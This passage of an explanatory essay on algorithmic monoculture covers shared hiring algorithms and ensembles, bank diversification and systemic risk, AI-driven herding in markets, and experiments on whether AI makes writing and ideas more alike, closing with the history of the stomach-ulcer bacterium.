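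The concession Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about exploration, or trying options whose value is uncertain. If the first few people from an unusual background do badly by chance, an algorithm may rank similar people low and never correct the error. Hedden and Raghavan modelled this with two options of unknown quality, where everyone picks the one with the better record so far. When everyone shares one record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all abandon it, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, society identifies the better option more often this way.

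In hiring, firms can't all take the same person, so even a shared ranking forces some of them to try less familiar candidates. Separate rankings still did better than a shared one in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. Real platforms reduce the problem by showing some options whose quality is uncertain, and users who ignore the recommendations also provide new information.

### Whether one ensemble could replace many algorithms

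Hedden and Raghavan respond to their own concession by proposing an ensemble, a shared algorithm that combines all the separate ones. In their simulation of 1,000 applicants, an ensemble that averaged every firm's score for each applicant led to the best hires, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The ensemble did best because it used all the scores in every decision, whereas each separate firm used only its own.

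In the simulation, firms' errors were independent. Each score had a typical error of 0.5, so an average of ten would have an error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be only as accurate as an average of about 1.8 independent scores, with an error of about 0.37. Correlation also makes separate algorithms less useful, so it doesn't by itself favour either system.

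It is less clear who would build the ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a vendor would have to collect the opinions of each firm's hiring managers, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. A firm that is good at spotting overlooked talent has a commercial reason to keep its method secret. And somebody must keep paying for the separate evaluations once every firm relies on the combined score. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm can profit from information that the shared algorithm lacks. But in the two-firm example, each firm abandons its own evaluator even though both would be better off if both kept theirs. Competition limits the loss but does not ensure that firms produce as much independent information as would be best for them all.

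The ensemble would also be a single point of failure. Averaging protects against one evaluator's mistake but not against a mistake in the averaging program, just as von Neumann's voting machines could not be more reliable than the component that counted their votes. A faulty update or corrupted data feed would affect every firm on the same day. Bommasani and colleagues note that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers, including US federal agencies. Letting each firm run its own copy would protect against such an outage, but the copies would still share any flaw in the program.

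### Training models to fail separately

A vendor could give each customer a different model instead of combining many models into one. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how independent such models can be if the vendor has only one dataset. Suppose a newly trained model has a probability q of misjudging a particular person. If the vendor trained k models on separate datasets, the probability that all of them misjudge that person would be qᵏ. With q = 0.2 and five models, that is about 0.03 percent.

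How close a single dataset can come to this depends on the source of the error. Many training methods make random choices, such as the order in which they process examples. If a mistake comes from those choices, training again on the same data with new ones may avoid it. Some methods are "replicable", which means that they usually produce the same model from different datasets if the random choices stay the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that when several models are trained with such a method, each with new random choices, the chance that all of them misjudge the person shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

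Retraining does not help when the cause is missing data. Cohen and colleagues describe a small group of qualified applicants who do not appear in the dataset, so no model has any evidence that they are qualified. If the group makes up one in 1,000 applicants, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from the group. The chance falls to 5 percent with a sample of 3,000 and to 0.09 percent with 7,000. In such cases, reducing the probability of joint failure to γ can require enlarging the dataset by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

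That is a modest requirement if the vendor can draw more people at random from the whole population. But if the vendor trains on the records of past employees, even a very large set of records will include few people whom employers never hired.

### Lower average quality and simultaneous failure

"Monoculture" covers two harms. A shared algorithm can make decisions slightly worse on average, or it can make nearly everyone fail together on rare occasions. Suppose that a hundred hospitals with separate methods each miss 5 percent of serious infections. A shared algorithm would miss only 4 percent in most years, but 40 percent once in 50 years, when a new strain appeared. Its long-run average of 4.7 percent would still be better than that of the separate methods. In the bad year, though, every hospital would miss 40 percent, and none would have a different method whose results could reveal the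 problem.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, Peng and Garg's comparison of hires, and the proof that free choice loses at most half of the achievable value all concern average quality. None of their models includes an event that disables the shared algorithm, so a small average loss does not mean that losses in the worst year will be small. Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble also improves average quality but does not remove the danger of a common breakdown. Their argument about how many people go without when the number of jobs is fixed does not apply to the patients in the bad year, because an infection missed at one hospital doesn't free a correct diagnosis for somebody else.

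The studies of repeated rejection show that, in ordinary conditions, several systems can fail the same applicant or speaker more often than independent systems would. They don't measure how often an event makes those systems fail most people at once. Cohen and colleagues' methods also address failures that affect one person at a time. Five models from different training runs might not all make the same mistake about an applicant, but all five would still stop if they ran on one vendor's servers and those servers went down.

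## Financial markets: safe institutions and an unsafe system

Employers that share an algorithm may each end up with slightly worse hires, but banks that copy one another can each become safer while a collapse of the whole system becomes more likely. This happens because a bank can diversify without making the banking system more diverse. A bank diversifies by spreading its money over many kinds of asset, but if every bank spreads its money over everything, they all hold the same assets and the system lacks the differences between banks that would make it diverse.

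Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, who had earlier worked out when large food webs become unstable, described this conflict in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). Nicholas Beale and colleagues studied it in more detail the same year, in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*.

### Two banks and two assets

Suppose there are two banks and two assets, and each asset has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming worthless. The banks can specialise, each holding a different asset, or diversify, both putting half their money in each asset. Which is safer depends on how much a bank can lose before it fails.

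| A diversified bank fails if it loses | Chance that a given bank fails: specialised / diversified | Chance that both fail: specialised / diversified |
|---|---|---|
| Either half of its holdings | 10% / 19% | 1% / 19% |
| All of its holdings | 10% / 1% | 1% / 1% |

If losing either half of its holdings makes a bank fail, a diversified bank survives only when neither asset fails, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. Diversification then makes a joint failure 19 times as likely, but it also makes each bank less safe, so a bank that understood its position would not diversify. If a bank fails only when it loses everything, diversification makes each bank a tenth as likely to fail and does not raise the joint risk.

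The bank's interest doesn't conflict with the system's in either case. They conflict when assets can lose part of their value, as in the model that Haldane and May used. Suppose that each asset is equally likely to keep any share of its value, from none to all, and that a bank fails if its holdings keep less than 10 percent. A specialised bank still fails 10 percent of the time. A diversified bank fails if the shares that its two assets keep add up to less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2²/2, or 2 percent. The two diversified banks are identical, so they always fail together. Diversification therefore cuts each bank's chance of failure from 10 percent to 2 percent but raises the chance that both fail from 1 percent to 2 percent.

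For N banks and N assets, where ε is the chance that a specialised bank fails, the formulas are

P(all fail if specialised) = εᴺ

P(all fail if diversified alike) = (Nε)ᴺ / N!

With five banks and ε = 0.1, the chance that all of them fail together is 1 in 100,000 if they specialise and about 1 in 3,840 if they all diversify in the same way. But diversifying cuts each bank's own chance of failure from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 3,840.

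Identical diversification can still be the better choice. With two banks, specialisation leads to exactly one failure 18 percent of the time and two failures 1 percent of the time, while identical diversification leads to two failures 2 percent of the time. Specialisation is therefore better only if a joint failure does more than 18 times as much damage as a single one. It might, because a surviving bank can take over a failed bank's customers, which is impossible if both fail. Beale and colleagues similarly assumed that the cost to society may rise faster than the number of failed banks, and their regulator has to weigh each bank's safety against that cost.

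Real banks can be in either row of the table, depending on the shock. A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, and the bank fails when losses use up its capital. Suppose capital is 8 percent of assets. If one asset class falls by 10 percent, a bank with all its money there fails, but a bank with half its money there loses only 5 percent and survives. If the fall is 20 percent, the diversified bank loses 10 percent and fails too, along with every bank that diversified in the same way. Capital of 12 percent would have saved these diversified banks. More capital can therefore make up for some lack of diversity, and Haldane and May recommended increasing both. They also wanted regulators to demand the most capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others.

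### How similar banks bring one another down

According to Haldane and May, banks grew more alike before the 2008 crisis as they tried to diversify. They relied on similar short-term funding, bought similar bundles of loans and managed risk with the same value-at-risk models. Such a model estimates a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. The estimate rises when prices become more volatile, so a bank that has promised to keep the estimate below a limit may have to sell assets. Banks with the same model and similar assets reach their limits at about the same time.

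In Haldane and May's model, a failing bank can harm other banks through its unpaid debts and through forced sales of its assets. Its creditors divide the loss from unpaid debts among themselves, so that shock usually shrinks as it spreads. But forced sales lower the price of an asset for every other bank that holds it, and these losses grow as more banks fail. Banks that held different assets would lose less from one another's sales.

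The paper's evidence is thin. Haldane and May noted that the world's five largest banks had become more concentrated and were in trouble, while the top five hedge funds were less concentrated and had done better. Banks and hedge funds differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of diversity. The physicist Neil Johnson, quoted in Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, objected that toy models need rigorous statistical validation before anyone bases policy on them. He compared skipping that step to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The two-bank model shows that the conflict is possible, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how large the conflict is.

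### How AI could synchronise markets

AI could make financial firms act alike, most directly through shared models and data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a case in which many lenders build on the same open-source components or data libraries. An unnoticed error in this shared material would lead all the lenders to underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. When the loans went bad, several large banks would lose money at once and cut lending to everyone else. In trading, firms with the same model might buy the same assets with borrowed money, and then all have to sell when the price fell.

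Firms that share no software could also end up trading in similar ways. The Bank of England notes that the whole market might settle on very similar model designs. Similar training aims could add to this. If two firms separately train models on the same price history, and both reward short-term profit and penalise large losses, both models may learn to sell at the first sign of a sharp fall. The Bank also raises the more troubling possibility that trading models could learn to make market stress more likely because they profit from it.

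Automated trading can react within a fraction of a second, which leaves people less time to notice and stop a chain of sales. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, give two examples of violent market reactions to small causes. Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4 percent in one day in August 2024 after a modest change in interest rates, and shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft jumped 67 percent after hours because of a typing error. Neither example shows that AI, rather than simpler programs or investors with too much debt, caused the move.

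Common suppliers also link firms, since one outage can stop many of them at once. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reports a survey from October 2025 to January 2026 in which 76 percent of financial institutions relied on OpenAI. Among all respondents, 69 percent did, while just over half used Google's models and slightly more than a third used Anthropic's. These shares total well over 100 percent, so many respondents had more than one supplier. The figures don't show how many firms used the models for lending or trading, where correlated mistakes would matter most, rather than for writing code or answering customers.

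In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of AI that could make a financial crisis worse. In order, these were the difficulty of monitoring AI, the small number of suppliers, the uniformity of models, excessive trust and speed. The ranking is based on expert judgement, not on a measurement of each danger. Excessive trust can work together with uniformity, because a model's good performance in calm years encourages its users to take more risk and check it less. Because the model is trained on past data, it may do worst in a crisis unlike any before.

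### What officials have measured so far

Official bodies have described these dangers in more detail than they have measured them. In April 2025 the Bank of England wrote that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread, although simpler forms of AI already helped tune trading algorithms. About half the firms in its 2024 survey only partially understood the AI they used. A year later the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It said it was running simulations and working with other countries' authorities to study whether AI agents might herd, or all trade in the same direction.

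The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, called for supervisors to get a better view of herding and of correlated positions that come from AI models. Its annual report, which opens with the chapter *Progress and peril* (2026), doesn't estimate how common either is. The report covers another shared exposure in much more detail, because many investors have bet on the AI industry itself. Specialist funds that lend directly to companies quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology firms in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in AI developers that then commit to buying their chips or computing power, so one disappointment could hurt several of them. A bust in the AI industry could damage lenders that had never used AI to make a decision, as well as lenders whose own AI was excellent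 and entirely original.

### A study of 99.5 million holdings

Meng and Chen made the most ambitious attempt to estimate AI's effect. They collected 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2013 and 2024, and concluded that AI makes losses in extreme events 18 to 54 percent larger.

To see whether portfolios were becoming more alike, they compared pairs of managers with at least $500 million each, using the reports up to 2022. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 if two portfolios have nothing in common and 1 if they hold the same assets in the same proportions. Two managers who each divide their money equally among ten stocks, with one stock in common, score 0.1. The average score was 0.089 up to the third quarter of 2016 and 0.100 after that. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose more, from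 38 to 52 percent.

Portfolio similarity reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic. Meng and Chen treat this as direct evidence of herding in a crisis, but portfolios can converge even if nobody trades. When a popular stock rises faster than the market, it takes up a larger share of every portfolio that holds it.

Meng and Chen couldn't tell from the holdings who used AI, so they measured how often firms wrote about it. They counted the SEC filings that mention "artificial intelligence", which rose from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year from 2021. They also searched investment advisers' descriptions of their own methods for similar language. They assume that firms that write more about AI also use it more. The yearly count of mentions had a correlation of 0.55 with portfolio similarity, but anything else that grew over the same decade, such as investment in index funds, could produce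 a similar correlation.

To separate the effect of AI from such trends, Meng and Chen used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that should affect the outcome only through the cause under study. They took the share of each manager's 2013–2015 portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held securities, and multiplied it by how similar other managers' portfolios later became. They interpret a high share as openness to technology. A simpler interpretation is that these managers preferred popular stocks before 2016 and continued to, so their portfolios came to resemble everyone else's. Meng and Chen tested for this in several ways, such as checking that the instrument still worked among managers with no index-tracking investments. They acknowledge that the tests can't exclude every other explanation and call their causal evidence "suggestive".

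The figure of 18 to 54 percent comes from a further step, a model of a market in which AI traders share part of their error. Their joint selling lowers prices, the lower prices damage the underlying businesses (for example by making credit dearer), and the AI systems then learn from the damaged figures and sell more. If each round of losses causes another that is r times as large, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

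With r = 0.15 the total is 1.18 times the original loss, and with r = 0.35 it is 1.54 times. These are the two ends of the estimate. The model calculates r as

r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is how much error their systems have in common, β is how strongly prices feed back into the real value of businesses, and λ′ is how far trading moves prices.

Meng and Chen did not directly measure the first three. They inferred φ, about 0.70, from the convergence of portfolios, so the estimate relies on the assumption that AI use and convergence go together. They estimated ρ at about 0.60 from the returns of managers who disclosed using AI. Those returns were 36 percent less spread out than other managers' returns, which similar investment styles could also explain. They estimated β at 0.28 from how long prices stay away from values based on analysts' forecasts, but accept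 that ordinary learning by investors could produce the same pattern.

The result is sensitive to these choices. In the paper's simulation, the share of AI users settled at about 0.4. Using that share in the formula, with the rest unchanged, reduces the extra loss to roughly 10 to 25 percent. If β is zero, there is no amplification, however many investors use AI and however similar their systems are.

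The data therefore support a modest rise in the similarity of large portfolios and give some reason to suspect that AI contributed. They don't show that AI made losses in any actual crash 18 to 54 percent larger. Meng and Chen had no records of trading within the day, and the minute-by-minute crash patterns in their paper come from their model. In turbulent quarters, differences in returns hardly changed among managers who disclosed AI use but widened among other managers. This fits Meng and Chen's theory better than its main rival, in which investors with different amounts of debt sell at different speeds in a crisis, but the data contain few turbulent quarters.

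### Better detection, tailored strategies and human herding

AI could also make a crisis less likely by improving how firms manage risk. The Bank of England points out that firms that manage risk better are less likely to have too much debt when prices fall, and so less likely to have to sell. In the two-bank example, this means the banks stay further from failure, so it matters less that their holdings are alike.

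Better detection of risk protects the financial system most when firms act on it early or reach their conclusions at different times. A fund that learns months ahead that its bonds are risky can reduce its debts gradually. But if fifty funds receive the same correct warning on the same morning, they may cause the fall in prices that each is trying to avoid.

AI may also increase diversity directly. The Bank cites a suggestion by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, that investment managers could offer clients more customised portfolios, which would lower correlations across the market. A retired teacher and a young engineer would no longer buy the same standard fund. But customised portfolios help in a crisis only if their owners also react differently. If one model manages both accounts and predicts that all shares will soon fall, it may sell both clients'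 shares on the same day.

Any harm from AI also has to be compared with how people behave without it. The value-at-risk models that banks shared before 2008 were much simpler than modern AI, and people chose to rely on them. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives reasons to expect too much similarity even without a common technology. Banks have an incentive to take the same risks as their rivals, because governments are more likely to rescue them if many fail together. A bank that becomes more like the others makes a joint failure more likely but bears only part of the cost. Fund managers have a reason to conform too, because they are more likely to be fired for losing money alone than for losing it along with everyone else.

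Meng and Chen include this career pressure in their model, but only as a reason to adopt AI. The model's human investors make independent errors, so it compares AI that herds with people who don't. In their simulation, limiting AI's weight in each firm's decisions to 70 percent reduced volatility by 26 percent, more than any other single measure. If people's errors are also correlated, handing decisions back to them would help less than it did in the simulation.

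Cecchetti and colleagues recommend stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move. But when Meng and Chen simulated a related measure, a "speed bump" that delays fast trades, it made the worst losses larger. The fast AI traders withdrew from the market, and the slower traders could not take their place as buyers.

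## Whether AI makes human writing and ideas more alike

Two investment portfolios are easy to compare, because each is a list of holdings. Researchers who study whether AI makes writing more alike have to turn texts into lists of numbers before they can compare them in the same way. They usually use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers (1,536 of them in one common version) that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, as Meng and Chen did with portfolios, and a score of 1 again means the closest possible match. The variety of a whole collection is then

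Average distance = the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of texts

If three essays have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their average distance is 0.2. Homogenization means this distance falls. Some researchers instead compare each text with the average of the others in its group.

Texts can be alike in wording, structure or content. Suppose fifty residents write to their council about a planned car park. If they all ask AI to polish their letters, the letters may share phrases and an outline, but one resident still warns about flooding and another about a blind corner. If they instead ask AI what to object to, all fifty letters may complain about traffic, and the council may never hear about the flooding. Similar content is a more serious problem than similar wording because it can deprive the council of information that could prevent a mistake.

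### Better stories, less variety

In the best-known experiment, Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024). They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, one could get a single three-sentence idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and one could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

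The raters judged stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas to be 8.1 percent more novel and 9 percent more useful than stories by unaided writers. A useful story was one that suited its audience and was likely to make a publishable book. Writers with low scores on a creativity test gained the most, and those with the highest scores gained almost nothing.

But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories.

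A collection can narrow in this way even though every item in it improves. Suppose ten writers each have a mediocre plot, and AI offers them all the same better one. If they all accept, every story improves, but all ten have the same plot. Each writer gets the full benefit of a better story and bears only a small part of the loss of variety, so each has little reason to refuse. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, and employers who all adopt the same hiring algorithm face a similar dilemma.

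Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out a mathematical version for wording. In their model, a writer has a preferred style r, meaning how often they use particular words and constructions, and gradually settles on a mixture of r and the AI model's style q:

Final style = (1 − λ)r + λq

Here λ is how far the writer conforms, from 0 to 1. If two writers conform equally, the difference between them shrinks to (1 − λ) times its original size. Suppose one writer chooses "but" over "however" 90 percent of the time, another 10 percent, and the model 50 percent. With λ = 0.8, the writers end up at 58 and 42 percent, so the gap falls from 80 percentage points to 16.

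Retraining the shared model on the writers' own texts changes the style they converge on, but not how much their styles still differ. Giving each writer a model that adapts to their personal style can preserve more of these differences. Thejaswi and colleagues tested this only in simulations, so real writers may respond differently.

The results of experiments on people are mostly consistent with Doshi and Hauser's. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total. On average, people working with AI produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, which researchers usually consider a large effect.

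### An experiment in which AI added variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They asked 844 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, participants ranked example ideas by creativity. In the control group, all the examples came from earlier participants in the same group. In the other groups, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. Each answer then became an example for the next participants, in chains of 20 answers.

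Seeing many AI ideas made the answers more varied, though no more creative. The effect, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.26 when they did not. Cliff's delta is the chance that a value from one group is higher than a value from another, minus the chance that it is lower, so 0.31 means that answers were further apart with AI in about 66 percent of comparisons and closer together in about 34 percent. Seeing only a few AI ideas had a much weaker effect (0.11), and only when the ideas had no labels.

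The two experiments had different control groups. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked alone, so they could not copy one another. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw one another's ideas, and their answers became more alike as each chain went on. Ideas from ChatGPT interrupted this copying. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants also saw unrequested AI ideas mixed with human ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for an idea to use in their own story.

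AI can therefore make ideas less varied than they would be if people thought separately, but more varied than if people copied one another. Most people outside a laboratory do some of both. The chains were short, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would eventually converge on the AI's ideas.

### Varied personas as a remedy

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that Doshi and Hauser's writers had converged because all their ideas came from the same prompts. They had a language model invent ten personas with different backgrounds, tastes and ways of thinking, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and write 30 plots as each one. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 on the 100-point scale, compared with 91.0 for plots from one of the original prompts.

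Wan and Kalman then repeated the writing experiment with 97 people, some of whom could request plots drawn at random from the 300. This time, AI ideas did not make the stories more alike. Average similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five.

The study was too small to establish that personas make stories more varied than unaided ones, with only a 55 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. It is better evidence that the original effect did not recur, because the margin of error for writers with one plot runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 0.5, which excludes the earlier rise of 0.87. However, none of the writers received plots from the original prompt, so the newer AI model or the different participants may explain part of the change. Ten personas could also make stories more alike if millions of people used them.

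Language models imitating different people produce less varied work than the people themselves. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had people write metaphors, then had three language models imitate each participant using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated collection was less varied than every human one, and the most varied simulated collection had about 75 percent of the variety of people writing without AI. Making the models' choices more random increased variety up to a limit. One model exceeded that limit, but about a seventh of its words were gibberish. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas from the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than people's ideas in all five datasets it compared.

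Specialised models may also help preserve a broader range of perspectives. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) reached this conclusion in *Narrowing the Horizon* after comparing the solutions to climate change that 29 models suggested, though they tested only one specialised model.

### What people leave to AI

The human part of Dong and Yakura's experiment suggests a simpler remedy. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI explaining and polishing their own metaphors. The table shows how similar the metaphors were to their group's average, so lower numbers mean more variety.

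| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the idea | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polishes the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Ideas from AI made both groups' metaphors more alike and removed most of the extra variety that non-native speakers had contributed. When AI only polished the writing, the metaphors stayed almost as varied as they were without it, but the explanations became more alike, so AI had standardised the expression and left the ideas varied. Other people gave higher ratings to metaphors based on AI's ideas, so most writers have a reason to choose the method that reduces variety overall.

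Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a similar split in computer code. The study covers 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Many of these programs need a seed, a starting number that makes their random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 92 percent in May 2026.

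The text of the programs also became more alike, especially variable names and the routine steps for loading and plotting data. Burtch found no comparable convergence in contestants' approaches. The proposed explanation is that people tell AI which method they want and leave the details to it. If people start letting AI choose the method, methods may converge as well.

The result for approaches is less certain than for text. The average distance between programs' texts fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. The estimated fall for approaches was 0.0007 a month, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so approaches could have converged as fast as text did. Contests with more AI use also had slightly more similar approaches, an effect about half as large as the one for text. Kaggle differs from most office work in that it rewards people for finding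 something their rivals have missed.

### Student essays and conference papers

AI may change the content of a text even when asked only to edit it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When the students revised their essays after comments from an expert, they changed the meaning only slightly and in many directions. Three language models given the same essays and comments changed the meaning more, and mostly in one direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One grammar edit changed a student's claim that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

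Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits tended to turn essays opposing self-driving cars into essays supporting them, which would narrow the range of conclusions. Moving essays in the same direction doesn't always make them more alike, because the differences between them stay the same if they all move equally far.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, looked mainly at structure. They had one AI model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions and another score the results. The variance in scores for cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connect) fell by 68 to 78 percent, while the variance in scores for including several viewpoints rose by 4 to 46 percent. For depth of argument, variance fell by about half when the model was simply told to improve or rewrite the essay, but rose by 89 percent when the model was asked for a stronger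 argument with counterarguments.

Much of the lost variation was bad writing. When AI rewrote the essays with the simplest instruction, average cohesion rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5 in the weakest third and from 3.5 to 4.1 in the strongest third. The scores don't measure whether the essays contained the same ideas, since two essays with equal scores for viewpoints may present entirely different ones. Because no student took part in the rewriting, the results apply only to people who accept AI's version unchanged.

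In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, a conference on how people use computers, to see whether published writing had converged. Vocabulary within papers became more varied, with one standard index rising by 19 percent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. The papers could still have become more alike if they all used the same larger vocabulary.

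A more direct test is to measure the share of four-word phrases that occur in more than one paper. In samples of equal size, this share averaged 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. AI is not an obvious cause, because the rise began three conferences before the first one whose authors could have used ChatGPT and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest.

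Some words did become more common as AI spread. "Delve" was used nine times as often in 2024 as in 2022, but by 2026 it was back to its old level. Use of "underscore" also rose sharply and was still rising in 2026.

### Similarity scores and text length

Kosch and colleagues found that copyright notices printed in some years' papers had created a false trend in shared phrases. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found a more general problem, which is that some embedding models rate longer texts as more alike. They cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then to several longer lengths up to 150. The commenters and topics were the same each time, but with one embedding model the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With a second model it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with a third it barely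 changed.

People may start to write longer or shorter texts for many reasons, and this can mislead anyone who compares the similarity of texts from different years. An earlier study by Liu found that comments by conservative Reddit users became more alike after late 2022, while those by liberal users changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, whatever its subject or date, the random comments reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the two groups. On two technical question-and-answer sites, an apparent convergence after ChatGPT's release vanished once Liu and Shu allowed for the length of the answers.

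They then reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenization. They judged six of the 12 studies that compared different periods to be at risk, and four of the other 19.

Doshi and Hauser's result held in a new test with three different embedding models, in which stories by writers who had one AI idea were still more alike than unaided stories. A common correction, which subtracts the average embedding of all the stories and rescales what is left to a standard size, made the AI-assisted stories look less alike than the unaided ones. Liu and Shu attribute this reversal to the rescaling. AI-assisted stories are close to the average, so little remains after the subtraction, and rescaling magnifies small differences in that remainder. A measure without rescaling again showed that the AI-assisted stories were more alike.

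The problem affects the other findings to different degrees.

| Finding | Measure | Risk from text length |
|---|---|---|
| AI examples add variety (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Embeddings, random groups | Low |
| Varied personas prevent narrowing (Wan and Kalman) | Embeddings, random groups | Low |
| AI ideas narrow metaphors (Dong and Yakura) | Embeddings, random groups | Low for the metaphors, higher for the explanations if AI changed their length |
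| Code converges in text (Burtch) | Counts of words and symbols, over several years | Different measure, but program length could still matter |
| Code does not converge in approach (Burtch) | Embeddings, over several years | Higher, since changes in length could hide convergence |
| AI edits shift essays in one direction (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Embeddings, before and after editing | Some, but not for the reversed conclusions |
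| AI evens out cohesion (Inoshita and colleagues) | Scores from an AI model | Not an embedding measure, but the scorer may have biases of its own |
| Shared phrases rose and fell back (Kosch and colleagues) | Phrase counts in samples of equal length | None |

### Language, ideas and values

The evidence suggests that people's language becomes more alike when they let AI choose the words, but it doesn't show a lasting effect on everything they publish. Authors can edit what AI gives them, and fashions in AI-written prose can fade within two years, as "delve" did.

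The experiments are good evidence that ideas become less varied when AI supplies them to people who would otherwise have worked alone. Nobody has shown that this has narrowed the range of ideas in a whole society, and Burtch's study of real contests found no clear sign of it. Most experiments also leave a person in charge of the work, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out, so they provide less evidence about texts that AI mostly writes by itself.

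The evidence on values is much thinner. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to an AI assistant. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were 69 percent more likely to take no side than essays by people without AI. But participants decided how much to use the assistant, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Heavy users also felt their essays were less in their own voice, so the essays may not reflect what they believed.

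Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which 1,506 people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they later reported. Such influence would make a whole population more alike only if most people used assistants that leaned the same way. Assistants that leaned in different directions could push their users further apart.

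## Diversity of ideas and the growth of knowledge

A wrong theory that everyone shares can do far more harm than stories that resemble one another, because people can die as a result. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients contained no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Doctors largely stopped looking for a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers and treated them by reducing acid, which relieved the symptoms only until patients stopped taking the medicine. John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not get the results published and was eventually fined. Medical opinion changed only after Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 and Barry Marshall swallowed some, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics.

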